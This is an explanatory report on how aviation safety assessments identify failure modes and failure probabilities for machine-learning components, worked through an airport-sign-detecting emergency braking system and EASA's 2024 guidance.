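# Failure-mode identification in safety assessment of machine-learning systems

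## How a safety assessment works and where a learned component enters it

A safety assessment is a structured study of how a system could harm people, how likely that harm is, and what evidence would justify accepting the risk. Engineers do these assessments for aircraft, cars, railways, medical devices and chemical plants, usually starting long before there is anything to test. Failure-mode identification is the step where they list the distinct ways a component can go wrong. For example, a valve can stick open or shut, and a smoke detector can miss a fire or go off when there isn't one. The rest of the assessment depends on this list, because engineers can't estimate the likelihood of a failure or guard against it if they haven't thought of it.

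Safety assessment methods were developed for parts that break and programs that people write line by line. Developers of a machine-learning component instead collect examples, and a training procedure fits the component's behaviour to them, so no one writes down the rules it follows. Civil aviation is a good example of how this affects an assessment, because its procedure is public and unusually explicit about numbers, and regulators in the US and Europe are working out how learned components fit into it.

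The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines the basic terms. An *error* is a mistake by a person, such as a pilot, a mechanic or a designer who got a requirement wrong. A *failure* is an event after which a part no longer works as intended, including both loss of function and malfunction. An error can cause a failure but is not itself a failure. For example, a wrong line of code may sit in an aircraft for years before it causes one. A *failure mode* is one specific way of failing. Aviation calls a state of the whole aircraft that endangers people a *failure condition*. Most other industries call it a *hazard*, and this report uses that shorter term.

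### From function to verified design

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and each of its systems, work out what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong, and rate the severity of each result. They do not look inside the system at this stage. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can push an aircraft down near the ground. Its software may be very complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Engineers also have to consider functions together, since losing two related ones can be much worse than losing either alone. They make the assessment early, from experience and judgement, and revise it as the design develops.

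The preliminary system safety assessment comes next and introduces a proposed architecture, including its sensors, computer and warning light. The engineers trace how failures of these parts could produce the hazards on the list. They also look for shared causes that could make several parts fail at once, such as a burst tyre that cuts two cables in the same bay, or one design mistake repeated in two supposedly separate channels.

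The next step is allocation. Using that analysis, the engineers divide each hazard's highest acceptable probability among the parts that could contribute to it, so that every part gets a budget. They can either split the total or propose a budget for each part and check that the combined probability is acceptable.

Once the design is final, a system safety assessment verifies that the implementation meets the requirements, and an aircraft-level assessment then combines the results for all the systems. The FAA draws the process as a V, with preliminary designs evaluated down the left side and final designs up the right.

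### Severity, safety objectives and assurance levels

The severity rating determines how often a function may fail and how carefully its makers must develop it. The probability limits below are the FAA's for large aircraft. The letters are the development assurance levels (DALs) that Schumann pairs with the same severity classes in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour | DAL |
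|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | A |

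A limit of this kind is a quantitative safety objective. It is an average over a whole fleet, and engineers normally calculate it by dividing the probability of the hazard on a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority, working on the standard for Concorde, put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's own systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such hazards together. Checking every hazard against a collective total proved impractical, so the authority assumed, without a count, that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic hazards and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed to it and the rest of the guidance have proved acceptably safe in service.

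The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) applies the same reasoning to small aircraft with different inputs. Light single-engine aeroplanes have more fatal accidents than airliners and fewer systems that could cause one (the FAA assumes ten catastrophic hazards), so the limit for a catastrophic hazard in that class is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times looser than the airliner limit. The main system involved needs only level C. For minor hazards, the limit is 10⁻³ and the required level is D in every class of small aircraft.

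No single failure may lead to catastrophe, even if its calculated probability meets the numerical target. At the other end of the severity scale, the FAA does not require manufacturers of large aircraft to prove that they meet the 10⁻³ figure, because ordinary industry practice satisfies it.

### Why hardware gets probabilities and software gets process

Two pumps from the same production line will fail at different times because of wear, heat or small flaws in the metal, and nobody can predict when either will fail. Across thousands of pumps, though, failures occur at a stable rate, which engineers can estimate from service records or accelerated tests. The probability calculations were designed for this kind of failure, called random failure.

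Software does not wear out. If a program contains a mistake, every copy contains it, and the same inputs in the same internal state produce the same wrong result each time. Engineers call this systematic failure. A second identical copy offers no protection, because both copies fail together. It is also unclear what a failure rate for a program would measure, other than how often the program receives inputs that expose the mistake.

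*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that the standards for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probability and concentrate on disciplined development. This is meant to give enough confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. They write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. Exhaustive testing could provide the same confidence for a simple device, but the FAA accepts that for complex systems there would be too many tests to run, or that nobody could list all the states to test.

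The DAL sets how strict this discipline has to be. The severity class determines both the DAL and the probability limit, which are otherwise unrelated, so level A does not guarantee that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Assessments of conventional software do not use the probability limit.

### Reading a fault tree

A fault tree is the usual tool for connecting a hazard to the failures that can cause it. The hazard is at the top, and logic gates connect it to basic events, the lowest-level failures for which the engineers have a probability. Under an OR gate, any one event is enough to cause the result above, so small probabilities roughly add. An AND gate requires all of its events, and their probabilities multiply if the events are independent.

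The FAA works through a tree in which one catastrophic combination requires two failures. One is active, meaning that it is noticed when it happens. It occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its probability over a flight of two and a half hours is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The other is latent, meaning that it goes unnoticed when it happens. Its rate is 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and it can remain undiscovered for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is already present is about 4 × 10⁻³. The probability of both failures is the product of the two, 10⁻⁹. If either failure were enough on its own, the gate would be an OR and the probability would be about 4 × 10⁻³, roughly four million times higher.

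This pair of failures does not comply, despite the 10⁻⁹ figure. A separate rule for two-failure catastrophes caps the probability of the latent failure at 1 in 1,000, and here it is 4 in 1,000. Inspecting the part every 250 hours would bring it down to the cap. The rule is meant to keep an aircraft from spending long periods one failure away from disaster, even when the overall probability is acceptably low.

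The multiplication also assumes that neither failure makes the other more likely. If one power surge can cause both, the product is far too low, so the assessment includes a separate search for common causes. The tree contains only the events that analysts put in it. Many of these come from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts with each component's failure modes and traces their effects upward. If the FMEA misses a failure mode, the tree may well miss it too, and the probability calculated at the top will then be too low.

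### Models, constituents and the missing trace

An ML model is a function that turns inputs into outputs, such as an image into the answer "sign" or "no sign". Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are called weights in a neural network. In supervised training, each example comes with a label that gives the right answer, such as a mark someone has made on a photograph to show the sign. The training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's answers are close enough to the labels. Offline training takes place before installation. The developers then freeze the weights, so the model does not learn in use.

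A model on an aircraft depends on other functions to prepare its input and interpret its output, and these can go wrong as well. Aviation therefore assures one or more models together with their pre- and post-processing as a single unit, the ML constituent (Pai calls it a machine learnt component). Its developers also have to state the operational design domain (ODD), which is the range of conditions and inputs for which they designed it. Schumann, for instance, restricts an airport-sign detector to normal lighting and clear visibility. A careful ODD also describes how often different inputs occur, because a model that fails only in low sun is a much bigger problem at an airport where aircraft taxi into the sunset every evening.

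The top level of a safety assessment changes little when a system includes a learned component. A functional hazard assessment does not consider how a function works inside, so a missed warning is equally serious whether a neural network or a loose wire caused it. The difficulty arises at lower levels, where the assessment would normally rely on disciplined development to deal with design errors. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and trace any line back to the requirement that justifies it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this fails for deep networks because people cannot interpret the individual weights. An engineer therefore cannot match a requirement such as "detect a No Entry sign" to a particular weight or group of weights.

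A standard check on testing also stops working when the component is learned. Software testers measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have exercised, because untested code may hide a mistake. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 per cent and the measure becomes useless. The requirements are also less explicit than in conventional software, since much of what the developers want from the model exists only in the examples they chose.

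*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a review by the standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, compared existing aviation standards with typical machine-learning development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional development assurance methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

A frozen network is as repeatable as any program. Pai states that an identical image will always get the identical answer, right or wrong. The network's failures are therefore systematic, and it can't be treated as hardware with a failure rate, even though testers report its mistakes as a percentage. It differs from conventional software because its developers expect some wrong answers to remain however well they did their work.

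### An emergency braking system that reads airport signs

The running example from here on is an aircraft emergency braking system. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues devised it as a case study in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), and Pai later revised its architecture and safety analysis. The system scans for red "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis and warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a prohibited area.

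A forward-facing camera on the aircraft supplies video, which pre-processing turns into images of the same type as those used to train the detector. The detector, a deep convolutional neural network (a common design for image recognition), classifies each image separately as sign or no sign. Post-processing collects twelve of these results and confirms a sign if enough are positive, in any order, so one bad image need not determine the outcome. The number twelve depends on the detector's speed and the time available. An aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots has to detect the sign at a distance of up to 85 metres and still leave the pilot three seconds to react, plus room to stop. A confirmed sign goes to the braking controller, which can apply the brakes itself or send an alert to the cockpit through the flight warning system, but Pai considers only the alert.

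The ML constituent here consists of the pre-processing, the detector and the post-processing. Dmitriev and colleagues had no pre-processing and counted the confirmation step as part of the controller. Pai moved that step into the constituent because it is inseparable from detecting signs. This boundary affects what counts as a failure. The detector fails if it misses a sign in a single image, but the constituent fails only if it does not confirm the sign.

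The system is meant to prevent an aircraft from entering a prohibited taxiway or leaving the movement area, for example onto a service road. Pilots are expected to see the signs themselves, and the system alerts them in case they are distracted. The functional hazard assessment therefore rates loss or malfunction of the alert as minor, with a safety objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The assessment accounts for the pilot's vigilance only in this rating. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew error, so the fault tree cannot include a probability that the pilot misses the sign.

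A minor rating depends on how people use the network, and the same network can receive a much stricter rating in another use. Schumann describes three uses of a runway-sign classifier that share one network. Announcing signs to a pilot who remains fully in charge requires level D. If the system can also make an emergency stop, which the pilot can override, it needs level C, and an aircraft with no pilot needs level A or B. Pai's decision to leave out automatic braking therefore affects the ratings, because a version that controlled the brakes would need its own severity ratings for stopping without cause and for failing to stop.

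The list of hazards needed correcting even for this modest system. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as loss of the alerting function. Pai objects that an alert can be missing while the braking and warning systems are both on and working, because the network did not recognise the sign. That is a malfunction and should be listed with the opposite malfunction, an alert given without cause.

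In Pai's revised fault tree, the alert can malfunction because of the flight warning system, random hardware failures, or the controller, which may be acting on a wrong output from the ML constituent. Following recommended practice, the tree leaves out errors in the conventional software of the controller and the warning system, since development assurance is supposed to address them. It includes the ML constituent as a basic event with a probability. Pai acknowledges that this departs from convention, because the constituent receives both a DAL, as software does, and a share of the quantitative safety objective, which until now only hardware has received. It is disputed whether a learned function can properly have a failure rate.

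## Whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates

Safety engineers were arguing about failure rates for ordinary software long before anyone tried to certify a neural network, and the argument over learned models is similar. Some regard a deployed model as a program that either meets its requirements or doesn't, and conclude that a failure rate has no meaning. Others estimate how often the model will be wrong and use the estimate in the safety assessment. The choice between these views affects what the sign detector's developers have to measure and whether the detector appears in the fault tree.

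### The model as a program

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting that August, states the software view most bluntly. It says that a deployed model "is software" and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The title is the number of an aviation standard for machine learning that a joint committee of the two bodies is still drafting. The committee treats only the supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as subject to random failure.

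The argument depends on a frozen network giving the same output every time it processes the same image. If it always gets a given image right or always gets it wrong, no failure rate between 0% and 100% can apply to that image.

"Correct" is harder to define. Under Pai's strict definition, a model is correct if it gives the required answer to every input in its domain. Nobody expects a sign detector to do that, so none would qualify. SAE International and EUROCAE presumably mean something weaker, since they also describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On that reading, a model is correct if it meets its requirements, which can allow some wrong answers, such as "Miss no more than one sign image in ten". To find out whether the model meets that requirement, the developers have to estimate an error rate, and someone has to show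 that one in ten is safe enough. So under the software view, developers still need a number for the requirement, and the view doesn't specify how to choose it.

EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, in describing the committee's remit, contrasts AI with other avionics software because of its "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This seems to contradict the presentation, but it makes sense as a description of training. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that training can produce a different network each time, even from the same examples, because the procedure settles on one of many locally good solutions. Each network gives the same output for the same input, but two of them may miss different signs. An assessor therefore can't assume that a list of known errors, or a measured error rate, still holds after the developers retrain the model.

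### What a zero in the fault tree means

In current practice with ordinary software, the software view leads to a failure rate of zero in the fault tree. Ellims (2024), in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, recalls meetings in which FAA specialists in electronic engine control told him to use zero because nobody can know the real rate accurately before the software exists and has run for some time. He often enters 10⁻⁶ experimentally to see where problems might lie, but uses zero in the actual evaluation. This is one engineer's memory of private meetings, though it agrees with the recommended practice of leaving errors in conventional software out of the tree.

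Derek Jones, another member of the list, objected that if the rate is declared to be zero, software can never be found to have caused a failure. Ellims replied that the zero applies only to the calculation, and that the FAA relies on disciplined development to limit software mistakes.

That answer is reasonable for conventional software, whose developers try to correct the mistakes they find. It is much weaker for the sign detector, whose developers have counted its misses on test images and expect further misses in service. Entering zero in the tree would leave out a contribution to the hazard that they have already measured.

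### EASA's probabilities and the charge of inconsistency

In its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to list an ML constituent's failure modes and, where the assessment is quantitative, to derive a conservative estimate of each one's probability from measured performance. EASA asks for this even though its guidance starts from the usual position that only hardware fails at random and that software reliability is "not quantified per se". For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, *AI Safety* (2025), a paper given at the European Rotorcraft Forum, takes up this request by connecting the model's performance metrics directly to its failure mode, so that engineers can set safety requirements on those metrics.

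In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) told the same mailing list that the question had come up in work on the draft standard and that opinion was already divided, as it is over conventional software. He had seen a proposed version of the guidance that year and thought it inconsistent, because EASA accepted failure modes and failure rates for learned models while holding that software has neither. He asked the other members for their opinions and arguments.

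Nobody replied to Pai's message that month. The System Safety mailing list's *August 2023 Archives by date* (2023) lists 25 messages, and Pai's is the only one under its subject. The thread is therefore evidence that the dispute existed, but not of how many engineers hold each position or why.

Pai's charge is only partly fair to the final text. EASA limits its statement about software to systems without AI, so the two positions don't formally conflict. But a deployed model is still software, so the agency needs a reason to treat it differently. It says that learned models are less predictable because of their statistical nature and complexity. This explains why disciplined development might inspire less confidence than usual, but not what it means for a function that always gives the same answer for the same input to fail with some probability. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability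 in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

### Where the probability comes from

Two years after his post, Pai offered an answer to his own question. He accepts that the model is deterministic and places the chance in its inputs. Nobody can predict exactly which images the camera will deliver on a given day, but some kinds are more common than others. The model's probability of failure is the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong:

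P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Σ means the products are summed over every possible input. Because the model is frozen, w(x) never changes, and all the uncertainty is in p(x). The formula gives the share of inputs that the model gets wrong over an unlimited run drawn with these probabilities.

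Suppose a camera can deliver only four images, each showing a "No Entry" sign. The detector finds the sign in two of them and misses it in the other two. The images occur with different frequencies at two airports.

| Image of the sign | Detector's answer | w(x) | p(x) at airport A | p(x) at airport B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full daylight | Sign | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Under cloud | Sign | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
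| In a building's shadow | No sign | 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Against a low sun | No sign | 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

At airport A the probability of failure is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. At airport B it is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. The same network, with the same weights, misses the same two images at both airports. It fails four times as often at airport B because aircraft there face the low sun much more often.

The frequencies can even change which of two models fails less often. A second detector that misses only the sign under cloud would fail with probability 0.20 at both airports, making it worse than the first detector at airport A and better at airport B. A failure probability therefore depends on both the model and the environment, and a supplier's figure is incomplete without a description of the environment. Developers can't list every image that a real camera might deliver, so they estimate the probability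 from a sample, and a sample from airport A gives them the wrong figure for airport B.

The formula gives a probability per image, but aviation's safety objectives are per flight hour. Converting between them requires more information, such as how many signs an aircraft passes on a typical flight. "Failure rate" is therefore a loose name for what Pai defines.

The formula doesn't depend on training, so it would work equally well for a program that someone wrote by hand. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give a practical reason for assigning a failure probability to learned models but not to ordinary software. They argue that engineers have no workable way to determine the probability that new software will fail, and can estimate it statistically only after exactly the same version has been in use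 for some time. The developers of a classifier, however, can measure its errors in controlled experiments before installation. They can also calculate a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model is likely to do on new inputs than on its training examples. Kaindl and Kramer would use these figures to calculate the probability of the hazard, and if it were too high, the developers would retrain the model with more data.

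They present this as a vision, but when they wrote, the bounds available for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. They also warn that if developers add difficult cases to the training data, it may no longer match the test data, and calculating the bound normally assumes that it does.

Kaindl and Kramer suggest treating operating contexts as engineers treat temperature, since hardware also has different failure probabilities in hot and cold conditions. This analogy helps explain airports A and B, but it is limited because two copies of the detector that receive the same image will still be right or wrong together.

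### Familiar failures from unfamiliar faults

A model could have a failure probability without having any failure modes specific to machine learning. Salay and colleagues took roughly this position in 2017 when they examined how learned components fit into ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars. The standard requires analyses such as FMEA to find out how faults lead to harmful failures, so they asked whether learned components have faults and failures of their own.

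They concluded that a neural network can have faults that a hand-written program does not, such as an unsuitable arrangement of layers, a flawed learning algorithm or a poor training set. Some supposed examples are ordinary software faults, however. If a neuron changes its connections at random during operation, the fault lies in the conventional software that runs the network.

They concluded that failure analysis is no different for a learned component, and that the standard's existing recommendations on failure modes apply. They argued that these faults can only raise the component's error rate, and that every error is a wrong output for some input. Most software failures take that form too. They did recommend new tools for finding the faults, for example to trace misclassifications back to bad training data.

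They are right about the outputs, since a hand-written sign detector could also miss a sign or report one that isn't there. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because an error rate doesn't show how the errors are grouped, and that can determine whether the errors matter.

Two detectors can have the same error rate and the same failure mode, a missed sign, even though the braking system's confirmation step, which combines twelve results, protects the aircraft from only one of them. If a detector misses one image in ten and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that it misses all twelve images is 0.1^12, or one in a trillion. The detector at airport A also misses one image in ten, but suppose that the light stays the same throughout an approach. When the sign is in shadow or against a low sun, the detector misses it in all twelve images, and this happens on one approach in ten.

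Pai acknowledges that successive video images are not independent, but assumes they are when he calculates how accurate the detector has to be. He defends this on the ground that he is only setting a requirement. To verify the finished constituent, engineers would have to test it on realistic sequences of images, where misses can cluster. The defence works only if they do those tests. If they instead put a measured error rate for single images through the same calculation, the system could look far safer than it is.

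An FMEA that listed only "wrong output" or "missed sign" would give the assessor no way to tell the two detectors apart. This is true even if, as someone defending Salay and colleagues could fairly say, low sun is a circumstance in which the detector fails and the failure mode is still just a missed sign. Later road-vehicle guidance makes a similar distinction, with separate names for a limit of performance and the condition that exposes it. Some engineers have also found it useful to give machine learning its own list of failure modes. ECSS (2024), a European handbook for space projects, includes a failure mode taxonomy for machine learning and an example of an FMEA table.

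Salay and colleagues note that the cases that matter most for safety are often rare, so a training set may contain too few of them even if it represents normal operation accurately. Test sets have the same weakness, which makes clustered errors easy to miss. If one image in 10,000 shows a sign against a low sun, a random test set of 1,000 images has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Even if the detector failed on every such image, the test would probably not reveal it.

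### What each view asks of the assessor

An assessor who treats the model as software focuses on its development, checking the requirements, training data and tests against the assigned DAL and confirming that the model meets its performance threshold. Under the draft standard, a model can qualify even with open problem reports, which record known defects still in the product. Treating the model as software keeps unreliable numbers out of the fault tree. The threshold is the weak point, because if the model's errors never enter the tree, nothing in the assessment connects "one in ten" to the hazard.

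Treating the model's errors as probabilities makes that connection but requires more evidence. The assessor has to establish which wrong outputs matter, how often each occurs, and whether the test images match the conditions in which aircraft will use the system. Pai notes that these probabilities will change if the mix of inputs drifts, so they hold only while the developers can expect that mix to stay stable. For example, a new hangar that puts a sign in shadow could make them out of date.

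The assessor also has to check whether errors are concentrated in particular conditions. EASA warns that these error figures are averages, and suggests that developers look for regions of the ODD where errors are unusually frequent, then limit the system's use there or add other protection. For the sign detector, this means reporting the miss rate in low sun separately, along with how often low sun occurs.

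A failure probability does not replace disciplined development. Pai and EASA both keep the assurance level and add the probability to it. This seems right because the probability is only as reliable as the data and testing behind it.

A lower error rate is not always the best way to make the system safer. The textbook chapter *Safety* repeats an example from safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a pressure tank. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and cause more harm, so a relief valve may be the better choice. Developers who find that their detector misses signs in low sun could collect more sunset images and retrain it, which might halve the error rate. They could also have the system show the crew that it is unavailable whenever the sun is in the camera's view. The detector would miss as many signs as before, but the pilots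 would know not to count on an alert.

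## What aviation guidance requires and which lifecycle objectives it relies on

A company that wants European approval for the sign detector has to justify choices like this one to EASA. The agency's 2024 guidance is Issue 02 of a concept paper, which shows applicants what to expect before formal rules exist. The guidance isn't binding, but EASA can bring it into an individual certification project. The paper's *objectives* are things the applicant should do, and its *anticipated means of compliance* are ways of doing them that EASA expects to accept.

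Under Objective SA-01, applicants should assess the safety of every system that contains a learned model and address any issues machine learning introduces. The system should expose people to no more risk than a conventional system that does the same job. EASA also wants to disturb existing practice as little as possible, so applicants still rate hazards, set safety objectives and allocate assurance levels. EASA lists nine means of compliance for the work that machine learning adds, and only one of them is about finding failure modes.

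### The nine means of compliance

Under EASA's guidance, applicants should establish a taxonomy of the constituent's failures, then evaluate the possible failure modes and the means of detecting them. EASA doesn't supply a taxonomy, recommend a method for finding the modes or set a test of whether a list of them is complete. It comes closest to recommending a method in a parallel list of activities for companies that provide supporting services to air traffic control, such as communications. That list includes a failure mode and effects analysis of the item that contains the model, but EASA doesn't explain how to do one.

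This is the weakest part of SA-01, because the rest of the assessment depends on the list of failure modes. Even for the sign detector, that list includes more than missed signs and false reports. The constituent could also report a sign too late for the pilot to stop.

EASA gives much more space to measurement. Applicants choose metrics that show how reliable the constituent is, use them to estimate the probability of each failure mode, and add a margin because the model may do worse on new inputs than it did in development. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, would be a poor metric for the sign detector, because if one image in a hundred shows a sign, a detector that always answers "no sign" is 99 per cent accurate. The share of sign images that the detector misses is more useful because missing a sign is a failure mode.

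These figures apply only to inputs inside the ODD. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the *operational domain* (OD), the conditions in which the whole system has to work, and the two can differ. An aircraft may taxi at night with a detector whose developers designed it for daylight. Applicants are expected to need some combination of three things:

- a way to detect that an input is outside the ODD or the OD
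- a function that lets the constituent keep behaving as intended when an input is outside the ODD
- a function that keeps the system safe when an input is outside the OD, where it can't do its job at all

Such inputs are fairly easy to detect when they consist of a few numbers, such as temperature and speed. Detection is much harder with images, because no simple range separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

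Applicants also list their sources of uncertainty and classify each as epistemic or aleatory. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, as when the training set has no images of snow-covered signs. More data can reduce it, and EASA leaves it to the objectives for data and training. *Aleatory* uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as camera noise, and some of it will remain however many images the developers collect. Applicants should minimise it as far as is practical and assess its effects on the whole system. The distinction is not always clear, since EASA counts wrong labels as aleatory even though a second person checking the images could correct many of them.

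The other two means of compliance are closer to conventional practice. Applicants allocate assurance levels down to the constituent, then verify that the finished system meets its safety requirements. EASA adds that if the assessment relies on two components being independent, the applicant should check that their errors are uncorrelated. Two detectors trained on the same photographs might well miss the same sign in shadow, in which case the backup detector would add little protection.

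### EASA's nine-step procedure

EASA gives an example of how an applicant could combine the work on metrics, failure modes and generalisation. It has nine steps, applied here to the sign detector with invented error rates:

1. Describe exactly what the model receives and produces, and what conventional software does before and after it. The detector receives one image and answers "sign" or "no sign". Post-processing then combines twelve answers.
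2. Establish the constituent's failure modes. The obvious ones are failing to confirm a sign that is there and confirming one that isn't.
3. Choose metrics and set provisional thresholds that would meet the safety objective. For the first failure mode, the metric could be the share of sign images that the detector misses.
4. Work out how the metric translates into a probability that the model fails. If the detector misses 5 per cent of the sign images in a representative test, the probability is 0.05 per sign image.
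5. Quantify how much worse the model could do on new inputs, and turn that into a margin. Suppose the margin is two percentage points.
6. Repeat the translation with the margin included. The probability becomes 0.07.
7. Analyse how post-processing changes this probability. Combining twelve answers usually helps, but how much depends on whether the misses come singly or in runs.
8. Study the cases where the error metrics are unusually high and develop mitigations. Here the developers might discover the low-sun problem and restrict the ODD.
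9. Derive the safety requirements from all of this, such as a maximum miss rate and a rule that the crew must know when the detector is unavailable.

The order of the steps is questionable, because applicants list failure modes at step 2 but don't look for concentrations of errors until step 8, after they have calculated the probabilities. EASA presents step 8 as a search for mitigations and doesn't mention going back to the list or the calculation. Yet if the developers find that low sun causes twelve misses in a row, any figure from step 7 that treated the misses as independent is wrong. They would have to redo step 7 and should add the low-sun case to the list from step 2.

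Step 8 can also bias the estimate of the model's performance, because EASA allows applicants to look for high errors in the test data as well as in the training data. Once developers have retrained the model to fix what they found in the test data, the same images no longer give an unbiased estimate. In its verification guidance, EASA warns that another round of development may require a new, independent test set.

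### What passes between the safety assessment and development

The numbers in these steps come from *learning assurance*, EASA's term for the planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training. EASA draws the process as a W, with the usual requirements and verification on the outer strokes, and data handling, training and conversion of the model to run on the aircraft's computer on the inner ones.

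The table shows how SA-01 connects to the objectives it relies on. SA-01 cites the first five. It cites IMP-06 for the performance test, but that test is in IMP-08, so the table also includes IMP-08.

| Safety-assessment step | Lifecycle objective | What the safety assessment provides | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate hazards, and plan for inputs outside the OD | CO-04, concept of operations and OD | Known risks, mitigations and limits on use | Users' tasks, operating conditions and scenarios, including ones where the system performs badly |
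| Plan for inputs outside the ODD | DA-03, the constituent's ODD | Safety requirements, and regions of high error that may justify a narrower ODD | The range within which performance figures apply, and the boundary to monitor |
| Set margins for new inputs | LM-04, generalisation bounds | The largest margin that the safety objective can absorb | A limit on the generalisation gap. If it is too loose, developers constrain the learning process or change the system |
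| Estimate failure probabilities for the trained model | LM-09, trained-model performance | Metrics and thresholds | Results on the test set, with an explanation of any difference from the metrics used for LM-04 |
| Confirm that those estimates still apply after conversion | IMP-06, preservation of model properties | Metrics, which help to define acceptable differences | Evidence that conversion has not harmed the model's properties |
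| Estimate failure probabilities for the deployed model | IMP-08, deployed-model performance | The same metrics and thresholds | Results on the test set, with an explanation of any difference from LM-09 |

EASA cites IMP-06 in SA-01 as the evaluation of the deployed model's performance. But in Issue 02, IMP-06 is a check that conversion preserved the model's properties, and IMP-08 is the test whose results return to the safety assessment. The citation is probably left over from an earlier numbering. Applicants need both the check and the test because conversion can change the model's answers. Developers may store a network's numbers less precisely to fit it onto a small onboard computer, and the rounding could turn a borderline "sign" into "no sign".

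LM-09 and IMP-08 cover tests of the model, but the safety assessment requires the failure probability of the whole constituent, including the confirmation step. Applicants obtain that probability by analysis at step 7. Under IMP-11, which SA-01 doesn't mention, developers test the whole constituent on its final hardware, connected to the real sensors or realistic substitutes, against every requirement allocated to it. These tests check only the allocated requirements, so an applicant who wants evidence on runs of missed images needs a requirement about sequences, not just single images.

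*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) calls the ODD crucial to the developer's argument because it defines where the constituent must work and guides the selection and preparation of the data. A mistake in the ODD can therefore affect both the training set and the test set. If the ODD omits wet tarmac, which reflects light into the camera, the developers might neither train nor test for it, and a good score would not reveal the omission. EASA's safeguard is a review by specialists in both the surrounding system and the constituent.

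The range of each condition in the ODD can depend on the others. For example, developers might accept a low sun only when the camera faces away from it. The ODD can also include sensor properties that aren't in the OD, such as blur caused by vibration. Developers usually learn these details while training the model, so EASA expects them to define the ODD over several rounds.

These rounds produce *derived requirements*, which developers add during their own work and can't always trace to a higher-level requirement. Under objectives DA-08 and DA-09, they have to send these back to the safety assessment and determine their effect. Suppose the developers restrict the detector to times when the sun is at least ten degrees above the horizon. This is a sensible way to reduce misses, but it leaves the crew without an alert on some evening taxi routes. Losing the alert used to result from an occasional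 fault. Now it is a regular part of operation, and the safety engineers have to decide whether that is acceptable.

The exchange continues after approval. Applicants must specify in advance what data to record in service and what metrics and thresholds would show that an assumption no longer holds. EASA suggests repeating the original safety calculations with figures from service as one way to use these data.

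### When the generalisation bound is too loose

Under LM-04, developers calculate a bound on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation. EASA gives a classical example from statistical learning theory:

gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures the flexibility of a family of models by how many examples it could fit whatever their labels were. With δ = 0.01, the bound holds for at least 99 per cent of the training sets the developers might have drawn. The bound tightens with more data and loosens with a more flexible family of models.

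Suppose d is 1,000 and the developers have 100,000 training images. The formula gives a bound of about 23 percentage points, so if the detector misses 4 per cent of its training images, the assessors have to allow for 27 per cent in operation. The detector would fail a requirement to miss at most 10 per cent of images, although there is no evidence that it would actually miss more than that. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 million images. The VC dimension of a large neural network can be in the millions, and with d and n both at one million the bound is 83 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

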